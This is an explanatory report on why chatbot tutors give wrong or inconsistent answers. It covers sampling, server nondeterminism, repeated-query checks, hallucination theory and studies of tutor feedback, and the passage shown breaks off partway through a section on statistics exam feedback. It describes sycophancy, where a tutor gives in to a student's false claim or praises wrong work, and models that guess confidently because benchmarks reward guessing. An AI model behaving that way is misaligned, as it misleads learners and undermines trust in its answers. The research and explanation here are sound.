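# Wrong and uneven answers from chatbot tutors, and how learners detect and handle them

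## What a chatbot tutor does and the ways it can fail

A chatbot tutor is a conversational program, built on a large language model, that explains, gives hints, asks questions or comments on a learner's work. Some are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that students ask for help with homework. Others are designed for teaching, such as Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023. Both kinds can give clear explanations at any hour, but they can also give wrong ones that are just as fluent. Learners who ask because they do not know the answer will find it hard to tell which explanations are wrong.

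Many students use these programs. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, published in September 2026, 46% of 15-year-olds in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The chapter that gives this figure, *Student school life and beyond*, also reports that about one in five use them almost daily, while 14% never or almost never use AI for schoolwork. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in which 95% used AI in some way and 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain concepts while they prepared assessed work. Estimates for American teenagers range from just over half, from Pew Research Center (2026), to 70%, from Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026).

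Students make less use of products built for teaching. Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, in which nearly every student tried the tutor but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) mentions a study in which 40–47% of students never opened the AI platform when left to work alone. So the tutor most students use is probably a plain chatbot, without the answer keys and checks that a teaching product adds.

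### How a language model becomes a tutor

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and writes its answer piece by piece. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. A paragraph of explanation takes a hundred or more such steps. The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model until it gives high probability to the pieces that came next in the training text, then train it further to give helpful answers.

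The likely continuation is often true, which is why the method works as well as it does. But the basic procedure doesn't check finished sentences against the facts unless someone adds a step that does. When Khanmigo ran on GPT-4 Omni, DiCerbo explained in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* that it made arithmetic slips because the model predicted the most probable numbers instead of calculating. That explanation is now a weaker reason to expect wrong sums. Khan Academy's founder, Khan, describes the models in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* as far better at mathematics than before, and many of them write out their working before they reply.

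Operators turn the model into a tutor mostly by giving it more text. They place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the conversation, usually where the student can't see it. They can also add an answer key and course materials, such as the exercise on the screen or pages of the textbook. Socratic prompting is instructing the tutor to guide students with questions and hints instead of giving the answer. Designers adopted it because students with a plain chatbot tend to ask for the solution, skip the effort and learn less.

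Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) printed their tutor's full instructions in *Turning Errors into Successes*. Their 400 participants were adults who could not yet write an equation for the length of a fence. In one practice problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. About a quarter of the participants discussed their answers with the tutor, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

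For each reply, the software built a single text prompt from an instruction block, the conversation so far, and a closing line that asked for the tutor's next message. When the participant's equation was wrong, the block contained the problem, the correct equation, an explanation of it, and instructions to use Socratic questioning, write two to four sentences, and withhold the answer. Ordinary code had already tested the participant's equation, so the block also stated that it was wrong and the model did not have to work this out. After six replies without success, the code switched to a block with instructions to give the answer and explain it.

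In the sample conversation, a participant offers *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asks for the perimeter of the yard with no gate. The participant gets this right but then returns to *x* + 2*y* = 500, saying "we don't need that side". The tutor asks whether the gate takes up the entire side or only ten feet of it, and the participant understands. Across the study, participants reached the right equation in conversation after 131 of their 206 errors. They later scored 9 percentage points higher than people who had read explanations on questions like the ones they had practised. They did no better on the two questions that went beyond the practice, and they had spent nearly twice as long on the session.

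This does not show how chatbots perform in general, because the tutor was given the solution and other software did the marking. A student who pastes the same problem into a general chatbot relies on it both to solve the problem and to mark the student's work.

Common Sense Media describes Khanmigo as a chatbot interface on OpenAI's models, with safeguards for Khan Academy. DiCerbo recounts that Khan Academy staff reviewed a large set of conversations by hand and found that Khanmigo was more accurate when it had the human-written exercise, steps, hints and solution before it replied. They rebuilt it to fetch these every time and also gave it a calculator. By the time of Khan Academy's tests between October 2025 and April 2026, a separate "math agent" was checking calculations in the background.

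### What the older software did differently

Tutoring programs are much older than LLMs. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) describes the traditional ones as mainly rule-based. They chose their replies from scripts and their questions from banks that people had prepared. Somebody had to write every hint, and so had to foresee every mistake a student might make. Asher and colleagues call this the authoring problem, and it limited what such programs could offer.

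The labour gave editors control, because they could read each sentence before any student did. A wrong hint was the same for everyone who triggered it, so one complaint and one correction could fix it. These programs coped badly with questions nobody had planned for, but they taught well within their limits. Burns cites a review of 50 studies, which concluded that such programs could match human tutors.

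An LLM tutor writes its messages on the spot for one student. This means no one has to write the material in advance, but also that no one checks a message before the student reads it. No one reviewed or edited the messages in the fence study, for instance. Designers have been adding back some material prepared in advance. One tutor tested at Harvard had step-by-step solutions in its prompt to prevent false statements. Asher and colleagues suggest going further, with pre-written questions for the common mistakes and an LLM only for the rest.

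### Four kinds of failure

Imagine a class at work on the dog-daycare problem with a chatbot that has no answer key.

Two students can ask a chatbot tutor the same question, and one may get a clear derivation while the other gets a confused one that ends in the wrong equation. Answers can be uneven in this way because the chatbot draws each piece of text from a probability distribution. Variation isn't always a fault, since two good explanations can differ. Differences in quality matter because neither student sees the other's answer.

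Next, the tutor says that the four sides of the yard add up to 490 feet because the gate needs no fence. The correct total is 510 feet. This is a factual error, a false statement or instruction from the tutor, which many researchers call a hallucination. The tutor gives a reason for this one, and a learner reading quickly would miss it. Asking again may or may not help, because some errors appear once in ten tries and others nearly every time.

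A tutor can have the mathematics right and still misread the student's work. For example, a student might correctly write 2*x* + 2*y* = 510, and the tutor might say that the gate is missing. A tutor can also accept a wrong equation, or misread the course and recommend a method the class won't learn until next year. In the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, a parent describes her daughter stumbling over the word "usually" while reading with Amira, an AI reading tutor. Amira had her repeat the word and spend time defining it, but the girl already knew what it meant and had only failed to decode the letters.

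A chatbot tutor can fail partly because it gets little information from or about the student. Asher and colleagues note that students in the Khanmigo trial mostly typed a word or two or clicked a prompt the program offered. Khanmigo automatically receives the problem on the screen but not the student's record. In a test across 608,000 tutoring conversations, students solved the next problem unaided 3.4% more often when Khan Academy added a summary of their recent attempts.

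The last kind of failure involves how the tutor responds to a student's state of mind or to pressure from the student. A tutor may ask a fifth cheerful question when a student is close to giving up, or apologise and agree when a student wrongly insists that the gate removes the whole side. Researchers call the second behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. The participant in the fence study made this claim about the side, and the tutor did not give in, though it had the correct equation in its instructions. However, it had responded to the first wrong equation with "You're off to a great start", which is kind but doesn't clearly tell the participant that the equation is wrong.

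These kinds of failure overlap. A tutor that gives in to a false claim or reports a mistake in correct work has also made a factual error. Researchers define the categories differently, so readers cannot simply add their error rates together.

### From error to harm

A wrong statement on a screen does not damage anyone's learning by itself. The tutor has to make the error, the learner has to miss it, and the learner then has to act on it, by memorising a false rule, say, or by "correcting" work that was right. The chance that a given answer does harm in this way is a product:

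P(harm) = P(error) × P(unnoticed, given an error) × P(acted on, given an unnoticed error)

Here is an example in which every number is invented. A tutor gives 1,000 answers, and 5% of them, or 50, contain an error that matters. Learners miss 80% of those, which leaves 40. They act on half of what they miss, which leaves 20. The chance of harm is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2% per answer. Over an evening's homework with 20 answers, the chance of at least one harmful one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, about a third. (This treats the answers as independent. They are not quite, since a tutor that is wrong about a topic tends to be wrong about it again.)

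Because the chances multiply, halving any one of them halves the harm. A developer who cuts the error rate to 2.5% and a teacher whose students learn to miss only 40% of errors each reduce the harm to 10 harmful answers in a thousand. But improving one factor can worsen another. If students become less careful with the more accurate tutor and miss 95% of its errors, the developer's improvement leaves about 12 harmful answers instead of 10. Something like this may already be happening. False results remain among the reasons UK undergraduates most often give for avoiding AI, but Stephenson and Armstrong found that the share who give this reason fell significantly between their 2025 and 2026 surveys. Either better tools or habit could explain the drop.

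Putting real numbers into the formula is hard because error rates usually come from tests of the model, while detection rates often come from experiments in which researchers plant the errors. Multiplying one by the other works only if planted errors are about as easy to spot as natural ones. Detection also depends on the learner. A beginner and a student revising for a final examination may face the same error rate but have very different chances of catching an error.

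The third factor is also hard to define. Of the American teenagers who use AI, 63% told Common Sense Media that they get answers to schoolwork from it, and 25% that they use an answer as it stands. Copying a wrong answer is acting on it, and may lose the student marks. But a student who copies without reading misses the practice and may not learn the false rule.

Misjudging a student's mood fits the chain least well, because a frustrated student notices that the tutor is grating on them, and the harm comes when they close the window. Errors that learners catch also do some harm, because checking takes time and doubt can spread to answers that were right.

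## Why the same question gets a good answer one time and a bad one the next

For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question 6,930 times from August to October 2025. The question, of medium difficulty, was about batteries and light bulbs. It had four statements to accept or reject, and each correct decision earned a quarter of a point. The average score was 0.63, which is poor, since accepting one false statement and rejecting the other three earns 0.5. The standard deviation was 0.26, so a typical answer was about one statement better or worse than the average, although the question and the settings never changed.

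### Random sampling and temperature

Some of this variation is deliberate. The software draws each piece of text at random because always taking the likeliest one would tend to produce repetitive prose. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest pieces. If piece *i* has probability *p*ᵢ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

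*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Suppose only two words can come next in a tutor's explanation, "increases" with probability 0.6 and "decreases" with probability 0.4. At temperature *T* = 0.5, the chance of "increases" is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At *T* = 2, it falls to 55%. The chance nears 100% as *T* approaches 0, and at *T* = 0 the software takes the most probable word.

A low temperature makes answers more alike, which helps only if the most likely word is the right one. If the correct word in this example is "decreases", lowering *T* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 31%, and at 0 the model always gives the wrong answer.

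One randomly chosen word can also determine much of what follows, because the model continues from the text it has already written. Once it has written "increases", it will probably go on to explain why the quantity increases. Two students can therefore get answers that start the same way, differ at one word, and then give fluent but different explanations.

### Rounding on busy servers

Even at temperature 0, a chatbot on a company's servers can answer the same question in different ways. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' questions in batches, and the batch size can change the order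 of the additions. If two candidate words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the chatbot picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

The company's researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. After they rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, they got only one text. They call changing server load the primary reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers to the same prompt (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of software that removes personal details from medical notes, adds that answers can also vary because a provider may send identical requests to different kinds of hardware.

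Server load may also affect answer quality. Tschisgale and Wulff found that about 20% of the variance in GPT-4o's average score followed daily and weekly rhythms, with a gap of 0.14 points between the best and worst times. They suggest this happens because providers save computing power at busy hours, for instance by switching to compressed versions of a model. They had no access to OpenAI's servers to check this, and they tested only one question on one model, so the finding is too limited to guide when students should study.

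### Wording and pictures

Students rarely word the same question identically. In January 2023, Choi gave ChatGPT 78 pharmacology questions, each with four different lead-ins, some of which also asked for reasons or references (*Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool*, 2023). On 18 questions (23.1%), the answer was right under some lead-ins and wrong under others. Choi used each wording only once, so the effect of wording can't be separated from chance, and the study tested GPT-3.5, a model several generations old.

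Later models are much less sensitive to the instructions around a question. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with a plain request, with a long instruction to reason like an expert, and with an instruction to give only the letter of the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and no model's scores differed significantly between the three prompts.

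Changing one word in a question can also change whether the answer is right. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 21 questions about relative motion that had never appeared online, and asked each question 30 times. The English translation of one question contained the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 got that question wrong 97% of the time. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", GPT-5.2 got it right 80% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were right every time with either word.

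Chatbots tend to make more mistakes when a problem includes a picture. In *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, Bralin and Rebello (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve 1,203 textbook problems five times each. It got 96% right on text-only problems and 79% on problems with images. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, the scores were 100% and 46%. The two groups contained different problems, and the ones with images may have been harder in other ways too.

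Tufino and colleagues could find the source of the errors more precisely because they told the models to describe the picture before solving the problem. In one question, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat travels along it. GPT-5.2 described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction, applied the correct physics to this wrong scene, and chose the same wrong answer in all 30 attempts. A student who typed out the scene might well have got a better answer than one who sent a photograph, but this is a guess because neither study tried the same question both ways.

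### Different models under one name

Two students who use "ChatGPT" may be using different models. Bralin and Rebello point out that OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system in which a router sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it replies. Tufino and colleagues first ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, because OpenAI's developer interface accepts a temperature setting only in that mode, and it averaged 73%. With reasoning on, the average rose to 85–86%. Scores on a question about a pendulum in free fall went from 60% to 100%, but scores on the drone question stayed near zero. Ku found that leading models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the law questions when they answered without reasoning.

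Subscription plans often differ in which models they include and how much reasoning they allow, so a paying student and a classmate on the free plan may see differences of this size. None of these studies compared the plans, though, and a higher price doesn't reliably mean better answers. Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter and cheaper of the two Google models, averaged 97% on the relative-motion questions, compared with 89% for Gemini 3 Pro, and did at least as well as Pro on each of them.

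Models also change during a school year. Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Tufino and colleagues had tested less than four months after its release. A student who has learned by December which topics the chatbot handles badly may be using a different model by March. The new model will probably be better on average, but the improvement can be small. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of more than 700 hypotheses, ten times per hypothesis. Accuracy was 76.5% in 2024 and 80% in 2025, and ChatGPT answered consistently across the ten attempts for only about 73% of the hypotheses.

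### One hundred answers to each question

An average accuracy of 80% could mean that a chatbot tutor has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, or that it always gets the same four out of five questions right and the fifth wrong. Students would experience these two tutors very differently, and only asking each question several times can tell them apart.

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) repeatedly gave GPT-5.1 the same physics questions while collecting wrong answers for a survey of students at Duke University. They took 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, a standard test of basic mechanics, and 26 from a similar test of electricity and magnetism. They sent each question as a screenshot 100 times, at temperature 1, with no earlier conversation, and allowed only a single letter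 in reply.

| GPT-5.1, 100 attempts per question | Mechanics | Electricity and magnetism |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right every time | 11 | 11 |
| Questions right some of the time | 6 | 13 |
| Questions never right | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy over all attempts | 76.25% | 57.12% |

GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong letter all 100 times on two of the three mechanics questions it never got right. These are stable errors, wrong answers that a model gives nearly every time. Of the six mechanics questions in the middle row, it answered three correctly 98 times out of 100. On the other three, its answers varied between two or three letters, and the totals imply that it was right about 44% of the time.

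These counts give a rough idea of how much of the variation in mechanics was luck. For a random attempt at a random question, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the variance is 0.7625 × 0.2375, or 0.181. Differences between attempts at the same question contribute the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts at a question that were right. That average is at most 0.040, so less than a quarter of the variance came from luck and the rest from which question a student asked.

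The accuracy figures are a doubtful guide to what a student would see today. These models handle screenshots poorly, as the relative-motion test showed. The one-letter answer format left no room for written working, and Deutsch and Oca do not say whether reasoning was on. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1. But both tests have circulated for decades, so the model may have met the questions in training, which would raise its scores.

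Newer models also answer some questions correctly every time and others only some of the time, but there are fewer questions they usually get wrong. In the test by Tufino and colleagues, GPT-5.2 without reasoning was always right on 10 of the 21 questions and right less than half the time on 5. Gemini 3 Flash was always right on 17 and never fell below half. Its lowest score was 57%, on a question about the surface of a liquid in a container sliding down a rough slope.

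The evidence for models released later in 2026 comes from outside the classroom. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI agents analyse simulated financial data and decide whether returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time with the model Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. The test used only 40 data sets, and a long analysis gives runs more chances to diverge than a homework question does, but stronger models evidently still give inconsistent answers.

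Overall scores can hide this variation. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), a model's total score varied by no more than 1.6 points across five runs through a set of professional exam questions. A total can stay that steady while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The paper also warns that a model may be consistent and still be wrong.

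### Asking again as a check

A careful student might ask a question five times and go with the majority. If each answer is independently right with probability 0.6, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, the majority is right with probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If a chatbot's answers are independent and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time, but the student has to read five times as much. If each answer is right with probability 0.4, taking the majority lowers the chance of a right answer to 32%. When the chatbot makes the same error consistently, the probability of a right answer is close to zero, and the student gets the same wrong answer five times.

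On the Duke mechanics questions, a majority vote of five would leave GPT-5.1's accuracy at roughly 76%, the same as for a single answer, because the model already gets the reliable questions right and gets the split ones right less than half the time. A student could instead trust an answer only when all five attempts agree. The 14 reliable questions would nearly always meet this standard, but so would the two for which the model always gives the same wrong letter, and perhaps the third question it never got right. By a rough calculation, a unanimous answer would still be wrong 13–19% of the time, compared with 24% for a single answer.

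Larger tests of repeated questioning support this. Ku had all eight models answer law school questions five times each and found that taking the majority answer made no meaningful difference. The six larger models had little room to improve, since a single answer was already right at least 92% of the time. On very hard material, agreement can be almost worthless as a sign that an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, 50 per question in each run, many of them to graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to one of these questions agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a smaller check on Claude models from 2025 and 2026 pointed the same way. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of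 the hard science problems tested.

Better models do not necessarily make fewer consistent errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error stable if 15 randomly sampled answers all meant the same as the model's top answer. In two families of open models, the larger models made far fewer unstable errors than the smaller ones, but about as many stable errors or slightly more. A detector that looked for disagreement between samples performed at about chance on the stable errors.

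Reasoning can also make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With it on, they made fewer mistakes, and the number of problems they got wrong more than half the time fell by a factor of 2.7. But on one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the larger model matched rose from 30% to 49%. Wrong answers that match look like confirmation, and they are harder to outvote when a question is asked several times. A right answer that appears twice in five tries wins if the other three answers all differ, but loses if those three match.

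The calculations above also assume that each attempt starts from scratch. If a student types "try again" in the same conversation, the model's input still includes the first answer, which affects the second. The student can avoid this by starting a new conversation.

The evidence is mixed on whether a different chatbot is a better check. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another family made the same stable error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports more overlap. When models got one of its multiple-choice questions wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The two results are compatible. A second chatbot often gets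 right what the first got wrong, but when both are wrong they may well give the same wrong answer, particularly if one wrong option looks attractive.

Two conflicting answers are useful to a student because at least one must be wrong, which is a reason to check the textbook. If the answers match, the student can rule out little more than a random error. A chatbot that has misread a diagram or a term will probably make the same mistake when asked again, so it makes more sense to describe the diagram in words or replace the term than to repeat the question.

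### Inconsistency and trust

Most students never see two answers to the same question side by side, but they can notice when a tutor is brisk in one reply and rambling in the next. *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy, 2026) examines how people react to this. At Purdue University, 31 graduate students answered 4 verbal reasoning questions alone and then 16 with help from what they took to be a chatbot. The researchers were actually sending prepared replies in four styles: short bullet points with emoji, explanations of four or five paragraphs, lists that began with the least relevant point, and vague hints. Each student got each style for four questions.

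Although the styles varied by design, the students reported little inconsistency, averaging 1.97 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Those who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more harm to their learning (0.50), but they got about as many questions right as the others (0.07). When asked what had hindered their understanding, 86% chose the badly organised replies and 48% chose inconsistency.

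The link with trust is probably weaker than it looks. Students answered a question about how "inconsistencies" had affected their trust, and those who had seen none had little reason to report an effect, so the question's wording accounts for some of the correlation. The study also had no comparison group using a consistent chatbot. For accuracy, a modest effect remains possible because a sample of 31 is too small to detect a correlation much below 0.36.

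The Purdue replies varied in style and clarity but not in factual accuracy, so the study cannot show how students react when a tutor contradicts itself about physics. It does suggest that untidy presentation can make students trust a chatbot somewhat less, even when its help is sound. Students would not have that reason to doubt an error the chatbot repeated consistently in neat bullet points.

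## How often chatbot tutors state falsehoods, and why they sound sure

When a chatbot has little information about a question, it often gives a specific, plausible guess instead of saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attribute such guesses to how developers train models on text and then score them.

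### What the training text leaves out

Spelling patterns recur in millions of documents, so a model can learn them well. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the model cannot work it out from other people's.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by linking two tasks, writing true statements and recognising them. Imagine a recognition test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts. A statement passes as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. If a share *m* of these verdicts is wrong, then the share of falsehoods in what the model writes is at least

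2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible valid statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Standard training on text keeps δ small.

For a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the text, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so every date fails the recognition test. That result is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so *m* is 0.5. Here δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

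The number of facts that appear only once in a model's training text indicates how many others the text lacks. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This explains a tutor's errors about a minor poet's dates better than its errors about quadratic equations. Most school material appears many times in the training text, and for such facts the bound is close to zero. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong. Many of the mistakes students meet must therefore have other causes. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, probably because the model receives text in chunks rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

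A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as whatever the source texts contain. By that definition, a model that repeats a popular myth about the seasons has made no error. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the training text is free of errors, and it lists false source text as a further cause of false answers.

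### Why guessing pays

After this stage, developers train models further and could teach the models to decline when unsure. That is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored discourages declining. Developers compare models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks count only the share of right answers. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so even a guess with a 0.01 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave little.

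They propose charging for errors and stating the charge in the question. For a chosen threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) A model with a 0.6 chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should say "I don't know". Under the usual scoring, the same guess would average +0.6 points.

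*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, adds an experiment with 4,326 factual questions, most of them far more obscure than homework. Four leading models of late 2025 answered each question once, then again with a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model wrote two answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's right answers from 71% to 61% and its wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, from 28% to 9%. GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42% and its wrong ones from 44% to 14%. Most teachers would prefer the cautious version as a tutor, but it would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

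The experiment supports the claim that the usual scoring favours guessers. It does not show how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from that scoring, because nobody trained the same model under both scoring systems.

### Telling a model to admit ignorance

Incentives do not seem to be the whole problem, because the four models did not fully follow the scoring rule even when they were given it. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

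Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models follow a stated threshold less closely. When the prompt set the threshold at 0.75, 12 versions of four such models abstained on an average of 20% of short factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than a percentage point, when it should have increased it, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. *I-CALM* (2026) also puts the payoffs in the prompt, and Moon reads its results as showing that the reward for abstaining matters far more than the penalty for errors.

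The models in Moon's test were more likely to abstain on questions they would have got wrong. They correctly answered 81–84% of the questions they attempted, compared with 35–61% when they had to answer everything. But they were far too cautious and attempted few questions. A teacher who adds "say so if you are unsure" to a tutor's instructions can therefore expect more refusals, but cannot assume that they will fall on the questions the tutor would get wrong. Leading models may handle the instruction better than Moon's, which had at most 8 billion parameters in the main test.

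### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

The model learns facts and the form of an explanation from the same text, but the form is much easier to learn. Phrases such as "it follows that", numbered steps and exact dates are so common in that text that the model can produce them whether or not the content is correct. A student who bluffs in an oral exam tends to hesitate audibly, but a chatbot's wrong answers show no such hesitation unless its training or instructions add it.

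Bayes' rule shows what this costs the reader:

odds that the answer is right, given its tone = odds before reading × P(tone | right) / P(tone | wrong)

Suppose a chatbot is right nine times in ten, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. If 98% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones sound assured, an assured tone leaves the odds at 9 to 1. Now suppose a human tutor is right just as often but sounds assured in 90% of right answers and only 30% of wrong ones. The tutor's right answers are three times as likely to sound assured as the wrong ones, so the odds that an assured answer is right are 27 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) People used to human tutors may apply the second calculation to a chatbot.

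Fluent wording is therefore no evidence that an answer is correct if right and wrong answers are equally fluent. Hedging can still be informative if a chatbot hedges more when it is wrong. In Moon's test, though, the models reported nearly full confidence almost regardless of the question. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a "pronounced pattern of high-confidence errors" when GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity answered 60 test cases on Indian contract law.

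A model's confidence in an answer gives some indication of whether the answer is right. The probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right, but they matched less well after OpenAI trained it on human preferences. Moon took a model's ratings of its own answers, corrected them using questions with known answers, and used the results to decide which answers to release. At a threshold of 0.5, this released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. But a correction fitted to one set of questions sometimes worked badly on another, so a tutor using this method would need checking in each subject.

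### Mathematics help

Pardos and Bhandari (2024) reported one of the early measurements in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*. They gave the December 2022 version of ChatGPT only the text of algebra and statistics problems and used its worked solutions as hints. On 32% of the problems, the hint had a wrong answer, wrong working or inappropriate language.

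Pardos and Bhandari then took the most common of ten answers to each problem. Failures fell to nearly zero in algebra and to 13% in statistics, so most of the algebra errors were random mistakes that this method could correct. Ku's results on law school questions suggest that the method has since become much less useful.

In the learning experiment, 274 adults practised with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the two hint groups did not differ significantly. The researchers had removed the faulty hints beforehand, so the result applies to ChatGPT hints that people have checked.

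More recent models solve school mathematics far more reliably, but solving is only part of tutoring. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces KMP-Bench, a set of tests built from mathematics problems for kindergarten to grade 8. In one test, a model solves a problem and then two harder ones that follow from it. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved the last problem correctly 91.2% of the time, and GPT-4o 84.1%. Both models were already old when the results appeared.

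The same models did worse when they had to write new practice problems with solutions. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 73–75% of the checks and GPT-4o 72–75%. A failed check does not necessarily mean a false statement, because the checks also covered how well the solution was written and whether the new problem suited its purpose. But some failures were wrong solutions or badly constructed problems, and a student who practises on those may change correct work to match a wrong solution. Gemini's lead over GPT-4o is somewhat doubtful, because Shi and colleagues also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write most of the test material and to judge the new problems.

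### Feedback on a statistics exam

A chatbot tutor given an answer key doesn't have to solve the problem itself, but it still makes errors. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined feedback from a mock exam in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich in January 2024. Seventy students worked through up to 38 exercises on a platform that ran on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. For each exercise, the model received the task, the student's answer, the scoring guidelines and the lecturers' solution.

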